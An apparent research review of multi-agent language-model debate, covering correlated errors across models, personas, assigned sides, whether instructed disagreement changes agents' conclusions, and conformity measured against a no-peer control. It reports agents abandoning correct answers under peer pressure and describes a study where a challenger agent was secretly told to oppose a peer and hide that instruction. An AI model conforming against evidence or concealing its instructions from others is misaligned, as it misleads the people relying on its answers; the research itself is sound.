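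Asking for variety helped, with unique arguments making up between 45% (GPT) and 82% (Gemini) of each model's own main arguments. But each model covered only about half of the distinct arguments in the human essays. Together, the five models covered 73.9%, and they missed mostly arguments that only one person had made. Many of the models' additional arguments didn't appear in the human essays, though this doesn't make them worse.

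Yao's instruction to consider diverse perspectives probably failed because each answer came from a separate call. A model that writes a whole set of essays at once can avoid repeating itself, but an agent answering alone in the first round of a debate can't see the other agents' answers.

The time metaphors that Schaeffer and colleagues collected also suggest that different models often settle on the same idea. They asked 15 models from three developers to write a metaphor about time, and had a language model label what each of the 750 answers compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers. Some answers offered several metaphors, but among the 617 that committed to one, 85.1% used a river. Those 617 are the better comparison for debate, where an agent usually has to choose. However, time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tested, so this level of agreement is probably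 close to a worst case.

#### Do different models make different mistakes?

On questions with a right answer, a mixed panel is most useful if its members make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. In a second set of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. A panel of stronger models may therefore make fewer mistakes but have a larger proportion of them in common.

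Two wrong models can agree more often than random choice would predict simply because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Tieman and Markou (2026) correct for this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. For each pair among 38 models, they used the other 36 to estimate how often two wrong models would pick the same answer to a question. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, shared failure still averaged about 0.14. This score reflects both how often two models fail on the same questions and how often they choose the same wrong answer.

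Tieman and Markou then asked whether models that write differently also fail differently. They compared the models' answers to open-ended prompts, and found that the fifth of model pairs with the least similar embeddings shared failures about as often as the fifth with the most similar ones. A measure based on compression worked better. If two texts share patterns, a compression program can store them together in less space than it needs to store them separately. If $C$ is the compressed length, the distance between texts $x$ and $y$ is

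$$\mathrm{NCD}(x,y)=\frac{C(xy)-\min\{C(x),C(y)\}}{\max\{C(x),C(y)\}}.$$

Tieman and Markou removed the part of this distance that came only from which characters the texts contained, regardless of order. The closest pairs of models then had a shared-failure score of 0.167, and the most distant pairs had a score of 0.086. The correlation was weak (−0.216 after controlling for ability and embedding distance), and they did not test whether choosing distant models improves a panel. But the result is a reason for caution about choosing models for a debate because their answers look different.

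Shared mistakes also limit how accurate a majority vote can be. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and made their mistakes independently, the majority would be right 99.6% of the time.

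The paper adds that for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, and concludes that the group "knows" the answer but that voting fails to recover it. That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because if every question had four options, at least one of 15 models guessing at random would be right 98.7% of the time.

Different models also make similar errors when forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Some correlation is unavoidable, because all forecasters err in the same direction when an unlikely event happens. The correlation between human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3, but those figures come from separate research, so the true gap may be smaller.

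### Why similar agents can reinforce shared errors

Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, argue mathematically that similar agents are likely to keep their shared errors when they debate. In their framework, an agent first infers a "latent concept", the idea behind a question or message, and then writes its answer from that concept. Suppose that agent $i$, with parameters $\phi_i$, sees a question $x$ and $n$ messages $z_1,\ldots,z_n$ from the previous round. The probability that it writes a new response $z'$ is proportional to

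$$\sum_{\theta}P(z'\mid\theta,\phi_i)\,P(x\mid\theta,\phi_i)\,P(\theta\mid\phi_i)\prod_{j=1}^{n}P(z_j\mid\theta,\phi_i),$$

where $\theta$ ranges over the possible concepts. Without the product at the end, the formula describes how the agent would answer alone. The product is the influence of the messages. If each message fits concept A twice as well as concept B, five messages multiply the odds in favour of A by 32, and ten multiply them by 1,024.

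Estornell and Liu prove that, if all the agents are identical, the chance that a round of debate changes the most likely concept falls towards zero as the number of agents grows. They also prove that enough similar messages will outweigh both the other messages and the question, and show that expected accuracy falls as more agents share the same misconception.

These proofs depend on strong assumptions. One is that once an agent has inferred a concept, the question and the messages have no further effect on its answer. The formula also treats messages as independent evidence about the concept, so if ten copies of a model repeat the same mistake, their messages count as ten separate pieces of evidence. An agent that checked the arguments could notice that they all rest on the same faulty step, but the framework does not explicitly model such a check. The first two proofs also describe what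 happens as the number of agents or similar messages grows without limit, whereas most real panels are small.

The experiments test the theory on older models. On three of four benchmarks, debate improved accuracy less when the agents' first answers were more similar. The theory predicts this, but easy questions could also produce it, since agents often agree on them from the start, leaving little for debate to improve. The fourth benchmark was arithmetic, where embeddings measure similarity poorly because they represent any two calculations as similar.

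Estornell and Liu also compared same-model and mixed-model panels. The table shows the percentage accuracy of six agents after ten rounds of standard debate.

| Panel | Yes/no questions | School exam questions | Questions that invite misconceptions | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 GPT-3.5 | 84 | 74 | 63 | 88 |
| 6 Llama-3 | 78 | 70 | 55 | 33 |
| 6 Mistral | 82 | 65 | 51 | 19 |
| 3 GPT-3.5, 3 Llama-3 | 82 | 73 | 56 | 76 |
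| 3 GPT-3.5, 3 Mistral | 83 | 69 | 52 | 56 |
| 3 Llama-3, 3 Mistral | 80 | 69 | 49 | 22 |

In all twelve comparisons, the mixed panel scored below the better of the two same-model panels. Mixing also replaced half of the better panel's agents with weaker ones, so the comparisons don't isolate the effect of diversity. But any benefit from diversity was too small to make up for the weaker agents.

### Personas

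A persona is the part of an agent's prompt that describes the character it should play. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a survey, distinguishes three things a persona can specify: a background, which affects what the agent knows; a personality, which affects how it argues; and a stance, which is the position it must defend. Only a stance fixes the agent's conclusion, so an agent playing a teacher may reach the same conclusion as one playing a nurse.

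Yao tested how much detail a persona needs, using seven models and 100 questions on which people disagree. The personas ranged from a single sentence giving an occupation to a life story of about 150 words. Yao measured diversity as the average distance between the embeddings of the opinions in the answers. On most models, the occupation alone produced most of the total gain in diversity. It also raised diversity about 2.5 times as much as the best lightweight alternative, assigning each call a personality trait. Adding details such as age, race and location did not consistently increase diversity, and on three models it made the opinions less diverse than the occupation alone did.

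Adding more personas diversified opinions more than describing each one at greater length. Yao divided 20 personas into four groups of five and compared the groups' opinions. Between 59% and 82% of the opinion clusters in one group had no close match in another, against a baseline of 30% for two halves of the same condition.

These results show that personas widen the range of opinions that agents mention, but not that the agents reach different conclusions. For example, a teacher and a nurse might support the same tax, the teacher because it would fund schools and the nurse because it would fund hospitals. The embeddings of their arguments would be far apart because the topics differ. Under the definition of a position used here, the two agents would hold the same position for different reasons.

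Discussion also removes some of the variety that personas create. Giving agents full personas increased the number of distinct opinion categories by 46% when they answered separately, but by only 15% when five agents discussed the question. Telling the group to seek disagreement did not spread opinions any further than a neutral instruction did.

*Argument Collapse* tested a more specific kind of persona in its position-guided condition. It compared the supporting reasons in 16 debates in which humans and models had made the same main argument. Only 6.8% of the reasons were unique when five models wrote as the same contributor, compared with 18.4% when one model wrote as several contributors and 41.0% for the human writers. The reasons therefore varied more when the persona changed than when the model changed, but still less than the humans' reasons did. The models tended to give general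 reasons, such as the need for independent institutions, while the humans more often gave specific ones, such as the lack of flood protection before Hurricane Sandy.

#### When a persona fails

Some models don't sustain the persona at all. *Can AI agents make law?* (Ricaud and Galushko, 2026) reports 40 sessions in which agents debated and drafted a constitution for a community of AI agents. In each session, a single model played every role, including an idealist, a pragmatist and a libertarian. Half of the sessions also included the "Hegemon", an authoritarian adversary with access to texts on authoritarian constitutions. At the end, the debaters voted on every provision.

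The Hegemon voted against 94% of provisions when it ran on a Z-AI model, but in two of the six model families, Mistral and Elephant Alpha, it voted for every provision. The votes alone don't show whether the other agents persuaded the Hegemon. Ricaud and Galushko rule out persuasion using the first phase, in which each debater wrote its proposals without seeing anyone else's. In both families, the Hegemon's proposals were already indistinguishable from cooperative ones, so the persona had failed before the debate began.

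The evidence on these two families comes from only six sessions, four with Mistral and two with Elephant Alpha. But other personas' votes also depended on which model played them. The libertarian voted against 37.2% of provisions when played by Gemini, 3% when played by Mistral and none when played by Elephant Alpha.

Even when the Hegemon kept to its role, it had no detectable effect on which themes the constitutions covered, perhaps because a single vote could not defeat a provision. The choice of model had a clear effect on the themes, with Z-AI's model devoting half of its provisions to cognitive autonomy and expression, compared with 12% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS.

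Telling agents to debate may make their personas less stable. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) calls this effect counterintuitive and cites a 2024 study by Baltaji and colleagues that observed it.

### Assigned sides

A designer can create opposition by telling each agent which answer to defend. Debates for a judge usually work this way. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had two debaters defend different answers to a question about a story that the judge could not read. Only one answer was right, so one debater had to argue for a wrong answer, regardless of what it would have said if asked directly. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton and colleagues assigned sides too, but also tested a version in which a debater could choose its answer.

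In this design, neither debater has to believe what it says, so their opposing statements show only that they followed instructions. Finding out whether their positions differ requires asking each agent separately for its own answer, as Qian's study does even when it forces agents to disagree. Giving agents different facts can also create disagreement, without dictating any agent's conclusion.

Letting agents choose their sides doesn't ensure that they defend positions they hold, because the choice can depend partly on the audience. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), debaters choose which of two stances to defend in order to convince a judge. Models became substantially more likely to switch from their baseline stance when the prompt described a judge with opposing views. The paper also reports that debaters are more persuasive when they argue for what it calls their own beliefs,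 so two debaters with assigned sides may not be evenly matched.

Research on people suggests that sincere dissent has an advantage over assigned dissent. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a dissenter who actually held a minority view with three forms of devil's advocate. The authentic dissenter stimulated the others' thinking more than any of the three.

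It is unclear whether this applies to language models. People may discount an objection when they know that the person raising it is playing a role. An agent in a debate usually receives only the text of a message, so it may have no sign that a peer's objection was assigned. The objection might then work as well as a sincere one. But sincere dissenters may also argue better, and the persuasiveness result suggests that this could be true of models too. An experimenter could test whether agents discount assigned objections by showing them the same objection twice, labelled once as the peer's own view and once as an assigned role.

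## When agents say they disagree, do their positions change?

A designer can get almost any amount of objection from a panel of agents by telling them to be critical. Qian's study of opinion questions tests whether the agents' answers also change. Agents told to be critical wrote more critical replies, but in two-agent debates they kept the option they already held in about 95% of turns.

The study doesn't show why the agents kept their positions. They may have had little to disagree about, or they may have stuck to what they had already written.

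### The design

Panels of two or three agents debated 50 questions from GlobalOpinionQA. Each panel used a single model, different models from one developer, or models from different developers. On every turn after its first answer, an agent received a message from a peer, the earlier public messages in the thread, and an instruction that set the tone for that turn.

The friendly instruction was for agents to look for common ground, concede points readily, and keep disagreeing only for "a strong, specific reason". The hostile instruction was to look for hidden assumptions, missing evidence and counterexamples, and to agree only if "genuinely convinced after trying hard to refute" the other side. Neutral turns had no tone instruction.

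Both instructions set a threshold for agreeing, low in one case and high in the other. An obedient model would therefore report more disagreement under the hostile instruction even if nothing else about it had changed. To find out what else changed, the study uses five measures, which it calls layers:

- Layer A is the agreement label an agent gives its own reply.
- Layer B is a blind judge's rating of the same reply.
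- Layer C compares an agent's position on one turn with its position on its next turn.
- Layer D reads the probabilities that a model assigns to the survey options and to statements about its own earlier text.
- Layer E compares an agent's last position with its first.

Some results from an earlier version of the preprint help to interpret the current ones. That version used panels of different models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6), a three-level agreement label, and different tests in place of the current Layers C and D.

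### What agents report and what they write

The tone instruction had a large effect on the labels. Across the panels, agents labelled 70.7% to 96.3% of their replies "strongly agree" under the friendly instruction, and 9.5% to 19.3% under the hostile one. The hostile instruction mostly produced qualified replies, since agents almost never chose "strongly disagree".

In the earlier version, 74.8% of replies in friendly debates were labelled as full agreement, compared with 24.4% in hostile ones. Most of this gap was already present in single-round debates, where the share fell from 68.0% to 23.0%. Agreement was lower under the hostile instruction for all 50 questions, so a few divisive topics can't explain the result. The drop was about 60 percentage points for each of the two Claude models and 32 for GPT-5.5.

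The choice of model can affect how often agents say they agree even more than the tone does. In a pilot on ten questions, each panel used a single model and the neutral instruction. Gemini agents labelled 100% of their replies as full agreement, GPT-5.5 agents 92.4%, Opus agents 66.3% and Sonnet agents 16.1%. Ten questions are too few for precise estimates, but the 84-point gap between Gemini and Sonnet is unlikely to be due to chance. One panel may therefore report more disagreement than another only because its model uses the word "agree" less readily.

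Agents might also have changed their labels without changing what they wrote. The blind judge's ratings test this. The judge is a Gemini model from Google, and its agreement with the agents' own labels ranged from 0.71 to 0.85 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases in which two raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share in which they would be expected to agree by chance. A score of 0 therefore means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The replies thus contained roughly as much disagreement as their labels indicated.

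This result depends on the judge. In a check on 50 replies, Claude Opus 5.5 gave the same rating as Gemini 44 times (kappa 0.83). A human rater agreed with Gemini 43 times (kappa 0.80), but the rater was an author of the study and checked Gemini's labels rather than rating the replies independently.

The judge, Gemini, did less well on a stricter human test in the earlier version, in which two annotators rated 107 replies. Gemini matched the first annotator on the severity of disagreement about as well as the two annotators matched each other (kappas of 0.61 and 0.58). It was much less reliable on whether a reply supported or opposed the peer overall, with a kappa of only 0.28, compared with 0.53 between the annotators. The current version gives the judge a more detailed rubric, which may have helped, but no comparable test with independent annotators shows that it did.

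Labels and text also matched less closely when the agents pushed back. Across all replies in the earlier pilot, the correlation between an agent's label and the judge's rating was 0.81, but many of those replies were plain agreement, which is easy to classify. Among replies in which either the agent or the judge noted some pushback, the correlation fell to 0.34. Labels therefore show fairly well whether an agent objected, but only roughly how strongly.

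In the earlier version's debates, the judge classed 38.4% of hostile replies as challenges, compared with 7.9% of friendly ones. Hostile replies were also less likely to merely restate a view (14.0%, compared with 31.0%) and more likely to concede a point (17.5%, compared with 8.8%). Agents looking for faults in an argument apparently also find more points to concede.

### Does the disagreement outlast the instruction?

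If an agent objects only because its prompt tells it to, it should stop objecting when that instruction is removed. The earlier version tested this on replies that agents had labelled as disagreement under the hostile instruction. It had the same model answer the same message twice more, once without that instruction and once with it.

The second repeat, which keeps the instruction, is essential because a model's label can change by chance. In the pilot, 9 of 14 replies returned to agreement when the instruction was removed, but 5 of those 9 also did so when it was kept. Removing the instruction could therefore explain only four of the returns, although the first repeat alone would suggest that most of the disagreement was obedience to the instruction.

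The larger test covered 39 first-round replies on 19 questions. Averaged by question, the share of replies that returned to agreement was 11.8 percentage points higher without the instruction than with it, but the p-value of 0.0625 was slightly above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. A broader analysis that included later rounds found a statistically significant difference of 10.0 points (p = 0.016), but it relied on an approximation of what the agents had seen in those rounds. Some of the disagreement probably depended on the instruction, but how much is uncertain.

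In this test, agents changed their labels more often than their arguments. In the original run, 28 first-round labels returned to agreement after the instruction was gone, but the blind judge found a matching reversal in the text of only 11 of those replies. In the other 17, the label became more agreeable but the text did not read as a change of side.

### Conclusions from one turn to the next

Agents rarely changed their answers to the survey questions. In two-agent debates, agents chose a different option from their previous one in 4.1% to 5.2% of turns, depending on the type of panel. These figures include any changes agents would have made without a peer's message. Separating those out requires a control with no peer.

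A language-model judge also grades each pair of position texts as unchanged, adjusted or changed in its main conclusion. In a check on 50 pairs, a second judge agreed with the first on 48 about whether the conclusion had changed. The check deliberately included ten pairs that the first judge had rated as changed, a much larger share than in the debates as a whole, because these rare cases matter most.

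Neither measure shows how often agents changed only their reasons, because Qian doesn't report how often the judge chose "adjusted". A change of option may also be small, such as from "completely disagree" to "mostly disagree".

Consistent with the low figures, the agents also reported little change in their own opinions. In the earlier version, they rated how much their opinion had shifted on a scale from 0 to 4, averaging 0.91 in friendly debates and 1.04 in hostile ones. They reported far more disagreement with their peers under the hostile instruction, but only slightly more change in their own views. These ratings are weak evidence, since a model may not describe its own changes accurately.

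### What the probabilities show

An agent can become less sure of an answer without giving it up. A record of chosen options would miss this, so Layer D measures the probabilities the agent assigns to the options. This is possible only with models that expose those probabilities, and the study does it with the open-weight members of two-agent panels that pair models from different developers. These open-weight models include Inkling and Alibaba's Qwen.

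The first probe measures support for the survey options. After a debate message, it asks the model to pick the option closest to its own considered view and to output only that option's letter, with reasoning switched off. The probe uses the log probabilities of the 20 most likely first tokens. If $\ell_a$ is the log probability of letter $a$, and $S$ is the set of valid option letters among the 20, then

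$$P(a)=\frac{e^{\ell_a}}{\sum_{b\in S}e^{\ell_b}}.$$

Any option letter outside the top 20 counts as zero. Dividing by the sum makes the probabilities of the options add up to 1.

The second probe measures support for the model's earlier position as a whole, including its reasons. The model sees the position text it wrote before the peer's latest message and states how much it now agrees with that text, from A ("completely disagree") to G ("completely agree"). The probabilities of the seven letters come from the same calculation. If A counts as 1 and G as 7, their average gives an endorsement score:

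$$E=\sum_{k=1}^{7}kP_k.$$

The earlier version used this average for its own seven-point scale. For example, a model might start with a probability of 80% on G and 20% on F, which gives a score of 6.8. After an objection, it might have 40% on G, 40% on F and 20% on E, which gives 6.2. The model still mostly endorses its old text, but less than before.

Adding any text to a prompt can shift these probabilities, whatever the text contains. For comparison, the study therefore replaces the peer's argument with a dull sentence about a moderator noting the time, repeated until it is about as long as the argument. The effect of the argument is then

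$$\Delta E=E_{\text{argument}}-E_{\text{filler}}.$$

The study averages its comparisons within each question before averaging across questions, so that a question with many readings doesn't count for more than the others.

On the first probe, agents stayed nearly certain of the option they held. On the second, Qwen's endorsement of its earlier text fell after a peer pushed back, while Inkling's barely changed. We would expect Qwen's result if it accepted criticism of its reasons but kept its conclusion. Inkling's result is harder to interpret because it accepted corrections to its reasoning in the university debate, but a question about the text as a whole may not detect the loss of a supporting point.

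#### Why a near-certain answer is hard to interpret

A probability close to 100% leaves little room to detect a weakening. The earlier version shows why, because it used a different measure, the log-odds margin between the most likely option and the next one:

$$m=\ln\frac{P_{\text{first}}}{P_{\text{second}}}.$$

If the first option falls from 99.9% to 99% and the second rises from 0.1% to 1%, the first option's probability barely changes, but the odds in its favour drop from 999:1 to 99:1, and the margin falls by 2.3.

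The earlier version applied this measure to Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3, using 27 policy propositions such as whether space exploration is a worthwhile use of public funds. After each model stated its view, a different model argued the opposite side. Compared with filler text, these arguments made all three models less firmly committed to the option they held, lowering the margin by an average of 5.31 for Llama, 2.34 for DeepSeek and 1.25 for Qwen.

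A model that has only lost confidence can appear to have moved towards its opponent. If it starts with nearly all its probability on "strongly agree", it is at the end of the scale, so any loss of certainty shifts its average towards disagreement. To correct for this, Qian flattened the probabilities recorded after filler text until they were as spread out as those recorded after the argument, then subtracted the movement this produced from the total.

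After the correction, DeepSeek and Qwen still moved towards the opponent on propositions where they had started near the middle of the scale. Llama showed no clear movement. DeepSeek and Qwen also moved further after a strong, relevant argument than after an equally forceful one on another subject, so they were responding to the argument's content and not just to a new message. This is the best evidence in either version that one agent's reasons affect another's stance. But it comes from single exchanges on propositions written for the experiment, with different models from those in the main debates.

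Even the margin is uninformative when it is very large. In a follow-up run, Llama's margins started at about 26, so the leading option was billions of times more likely than the next. None of 120 tests changed its choice, and the margin hardly moved. Qian treats that result as a limit of the measure, not as evidence that Llama resists argument. Likewise, the near-certain options in the current version show that the agents were unlikely to switch, but not that the objections had no effect.

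### From the first answer to the last

Layer E compares each agent's first position with its last, because small changes could accumulate over a debate and an agent could also change its answer and later change it back. Agents ended with the option they started with in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons.

The earlier version found a similar rate with other models. In 8.0% of 150 cases, an agent in a neutral debate moved from one survey option to another. The figure is 18.0% with agents that started or stopped expressing a position that fits any option. In this version, a language model inferred the chosen option from the text, so some of those extra changes may only be agents phrasing their views less clearly.

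Since agents so rarely changed options, debate may make little difference to the panel's final answer. The earlier version compared 299 pairs of final answers, one written after a debate and the other from the agents' independent first views. A jury of three models read each pair in both orders and rated every pair a tie. But when the jury compared original answers with deliberately damaged ones, it detected all 16 cases of severe damage and none of the 12 cases of moderate damage, so the ties rule out only large differences in quality.

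### When agents do switch

Positions were less stable when a peer pushed back and the agent labelled its own reply "strongly agree". In these cases, the agent changed its option 55% to 100% of the time, depending on the panel. For example, Terra moved from "not a moral issue" to "morally acceptable" in the debate about homosexuality.

These percentages are based on few exchanges. In two-agent mixed panels, only 11 switches, including Terra's, followed a peer's "leaning disagree" and the agent's own "strongly agree". If at least 55% of such exchanges led to a switch, there were at most 20 such exchanges. With 11 switches in 20 exchanges, for example, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to three-quarters.

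Some of the link also comes from the prompt, which requires an agent's choice to be consistent with its reply. An agent that strongly agrees with an argument for another option would contradict itself if it kept its old one. The result is still useful for identifying the replies most likely to accompany a changed conclusion. An observer needs to know both the agent's label and which option the peer argued for, because "strongly agree" usually means that the two agents already favored the same option.

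### Forced opposition

Many objections in the main debates concerned side points and gave the recipient no reason to choose another option. A supplementary study avoided this problem by privately telling one agent to oppose the central conclusion of the message it had just received. The challenger had to defend a substantively different position with concrete reasons rather than just criticize wording. It also had to keep the assignment secret, so the recipient had no sign that the opposition was insincere.

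Recipients switched options in 7.7% of cases with forced opposition and 6.4% without it. A difference that small is hard to distinguish from chance. A study would need about 6,000 independent turns in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% threshold, and turns from the same 50 questions are not independent.

The low rate of switching is more informative than the difference. More than nine in ten recipients kept their option even when a peer made a full case for the other side, so a lack of direct opposition cannot be the main reason for the stability. The main reason might be weak arguments, since the challengers often had to argue against a conclusion they shared, and a model that has just defended one side may make a poor case for the other. To rule this out, the study would need challengers that had chosen the opposing option themselves.

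### Are stable answers firm positions?

The figures support the view that these debates changed how agents talked but not what they concluded. This view describes the debates well enough, but it has two problems as an explanation.

First, Qian does not report how often the agents started with different options. An agent has little reason to switch when its peer has already chosen the same option, so agreement at the start would lower the revision rate however persuadable the agents were. The table shows how much this could matter, assuming that agents switch in 5% of all turns and only when the peer holds a different option.

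| Share of turns in which the peer holds a different option | Switches among those turns |
|---|---|
| 10% | 50% |
| 25% | 20% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 100% | 5% |

The same overall rate could therefore come from agents that switch half the time when they meet real disagreement or from agents that almost never switch. The forced-opposition result makes the top row less likely, because recipients that switch that often should have switched more than 7.7% of the time when a peer opposed them on purpose. But the middle rows remain possible if forced arguments are less persuasive than sincere ones.

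The earlier version does report an entropy for the spread of options among three agents, which fell only slightly during debate, from 2.232 to 2.217 bits. But this figure can't be used to tell how many agents disagreed. Three agents with one option each can have an entropy of at most $\log_2 3$, or 1.58 bits, so the calculation must have used something other than one vote per agent.

The second problem is that a model may become committed to an answer once it has stated it. On the option probe, Qwen's probability for its own option was 45.9% before it stated an answer and 93.0% afterwards. The first figure implies that Qwen, if asked afresh, would have picked the same option less than half the time. Its later stability may therefore come from repeating its own text rather than from a settled view that survived criticism.

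That reading rests on a single jump in one model's probabilities. A more favourable possibility is that Qwen was undecided until it worked through the reasons it wrote with its answer. The probe also allows only a letter, without reasoning, which could make Qwen's first preference look less certain than it would in a full reply. An experimenter could separate these explanations by placing a different answer in Qwen's record, with equally good reasons, and checking whether that answer's probability rises just as much.

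Part of the stability may also come from the instructions. Every debate prompt tells the agent that its position may stay the same and should not change merely because the prompt asks for a report. This is a sensible guard against artificial changes, but the passage does not also tell agents not to keep a position merely because they have already stated it.

The study is also a single-author preprint that has changed considerably between versions. In the earlier version, the author withdrew a p-value calculated as if repeated turns on the same question were independent, and a comparison of different panels that had not matched how much text they produced. The author also redid an analysis of whether debate narrows the range of answers, because it had assumed four options for every question. The corrections are open and specific, but other researchers have not yet repeated the current results,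 which come only from opinion questions. On questions with a right answer, Wynn and colleagues found that models frequently gave up correct answers after reading their peers' reasoning.

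## When an agent changes its answer, did the other agents cause it?

The flip rate is the share of answers that change during a debate, whatever the cause. An agent may change its answer because it had to answer again (instability), because it saw the other agents' answers (conformity), or because their reasons convinced it (persuasion). In all three cases, a log of the answers would show the same change, such as A in one round and B in the next.

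Instability alone can produce a high flip rate, as in the earlier example of an agent with a 70–30 split between two answers. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* treats conformity and this kind of noise as separate influences on whether a panel settles on a shared bias. In *Conformity, Confabulation, and Impersonation*, Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney compared agents' private answers before and after group discussions and concluded that the agents tended to conform under perceived peer pressure. An experimenter who wants to show how much of a before-and-after change the discussion caused also needs to know how much the answers would have changed without it.

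### The no-peer control

In a no-peer control, an agent answers again without seeing any other agent's message. Everything else should stay the same, including the question, the agent's earlier answer and the wording of the request.

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, built their experiment around this control. Five agents, all running OpenAI's older GPT-4o model, separately answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice exam questions. They kept the 1,040 questions on which the agents disagreed, giving 5,200 agent-question pairs. Each agent then answered each disputed question again under three conditions, starting from the same first answer each time.

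| Condition | What the agent sees besides the question and its own earlier answer | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | nothing | 36.98% |
| Answers only | the other four agents' answers | 46.85% |
| Answers and reasons | the other four agents' answers and reasoning | 50.56% |

Agents changed 37% of their answers even when they were alone. Seeing their peers' answers added 9.87 percentage points, and seeing the peers' reasons added another 3.71. A researcher with only the last row, where half of the answers changed, might wrongly attribute all of those changes to debate.

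The prompts show an agent its earlier answer but not the reasoning behind it, so in the third condition it reads four other agents' reasoning and none of its own. This may make it more likely to change its answer than an agent that can reread its own reasoning.

### Sorting the 5,200 pairs

Because the same agent faced the same question in every condition, Hao and colleagues could sort the pairs one by one.

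| What the agent did | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Changed its answer when alone | 1,923 |
| Held its answer alone, but adopted a peer's answer after seeing the answers | 960 |
| Adopted a peer's answer only when reasons were added | 487 |
| Held its answer alone, then followed some other pattern | 143 |
| Kept its answer throughout | 1,687 |

The 960 pairs in the second row are the conforming ones. The conformity rate leaves out the 1,923 unstable pairs, because an agent that changes its answer when alone can't show whether its peers would have moved it. This leaves 3,277 pairs, so the rate is

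$$\frac{960}{5{,}200-1{,}923}=\frac{960}{3{,}277}=29.3\%.$$

Of the apparently steady agents, 29.3% changed their answers when they saw other answers. These cases make up 18.5% of all 5,200 pairs.

Some of the 960 may still be unstable agents, because each agent ran alone only once. An agent that changes its answer half the time has an even chance of keeping it in that run, and may then change it by chance in the next. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that a single control run may miss some conformity, but such a run can also overstate conformity.

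The size of this error depends on how instability is spread across the pairs. If every pair had a 37% chance of changing, 37% of the apparently stable pairs would change when run alone a second time, which is more than the measured conformity rate. If half the pairs never changed and the other half changed 74% of the time, the figure would be 15%. If some pairs always changed and the rest never did, it would be zero. Only a change to a peer's answer counts as conformity, but the peers are copies of the same model, so a chance change could easily match one of their answers.

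The flip rates suggest that chance played a part. When agents could see their peers' answers, 2,436 pairs (46.85%) changed. Of these, 960 came from the stable group, so at most 1,476 came from the unstable group. At least 447 pairs therefore changed when the agent was alone but not when it could see the others' answers. The peers' answers may have reassured some of those agents. But if the cause was chance, a similar number of the 960 conforming pairs probably changed by chance too, so the net increase of 513 changes is a safer estimate of the peers' effect.

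#### Evidence that the peers' answers matter

Agents abandoned correct answers much more often when no peer agreed with them. Among agents that started with the correct answer and kept it in the control run, 68.4% adopted a peer's wrong answer when none of the four peers agreed with them, compared with 6.3% when three did. A statistical model predicted which of these agents would switch with a score of 0.79 when it used how the peers' answers were split, and 0.48 when it used the agents' confidence and the length of their reasoning, where 0.5 is chance.

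An agent with no supporters might have changed its answer even without seeing the other agents' answers. All five agents ran on GPT-4o, so its first answer was probably one that GPT-4o rarely gives, and it might have given a more typical answer if asked again.

Hao and colleagues addressed this problem with a controlled experiment on 250 questions that an agent had answered wrongly and answered the same way again when alone. They showed the agent four different sets of peer answers, keeping its own first answer the same each time. Accuracy rose with each increase in the share of correct peer answers. Because the experimenters chose what the peers said, the agent's own leanings can't explain this pattern.

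Following the majority isn't necessarily a mistake, but copies of one model may share the same error. *When Identity Skews Debate* (2025) warns that agents may respond to who gave an answer instead of to its content. Hao and colleagues' prompts identify peers only by neutral labels such as "Agent 1", but each agent can still see which answer is its own.

### Moved by reasons, good or bad

Of the 487 pairs that moved only when reasons were added, 146 moved from a wrong answer to the correct one and 166 moved from the correct answer to a wrong one. The other 175 must have moved from one wrong answer to another. Most of these changes therefore shouldn't be counted as cases of successful argument.

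The reasons may have persuaded these agents without being good. The agents may also have responded to the message's length or repetition instead of its argument, because adding reasons makes a message longer and repeats the answer it supports. Some of the 487 may also have changed their answers by chance, as in the comparison between the first two conditions.

Reasons sometimes had the opposite effect. Judging by the study's counts, about 81 agents abandoned a correct answer when they saw only their peers' answers but kept it when they also saw the peers' reasons. Some may have noticed that the reasons were weak, though chance could also explain some of these cases.

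The revised version of the paper also interprets conformity differently from the first. The first version called conformity predominantly harmful, reporting that 63.6% of the 960 changes went from correct to wrong. The revised version counts 295 changes from correct to wrong, 349 from wrong to correct and 316 between wrong answers. The original percentage matches these counts only if it also includes the 316 cases where an agent replaced its own wrong answer with a peer's wrong answer, since (295 + 316)/960 is 63.6%.

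### What if the peer's reasoning is empty?

The clearest test of whether reasons matter is to vary their quality while keeping the answer the same. In the first version, Hao and colleagues reported that empty reasoning led 20% to 39% of "resistant" agents to adopt a wrong answer. They suggested that language models treat the mere appearance of reasoning as evidence.

However, these agents were classed as resistant because each had answered correctly in one run on its own and in one run where it saw a peer's bare answer. The revised paper reports new runs on 145 of these cases, with somewhat different prompts and messages. In these runs, 45.5% of the agents adopted the wrong answer after seeing only a peer's answer, so most of the apparent effect of empty reasoning could have come from how the cases were selected. Agents adopted the wrong answer in 50.3% of cases with empty reasoning and 48.3%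 with a bare assertion, a difference well within the range of chance. With a specific but wrong argument, they adopted it in 72.4% of cases.

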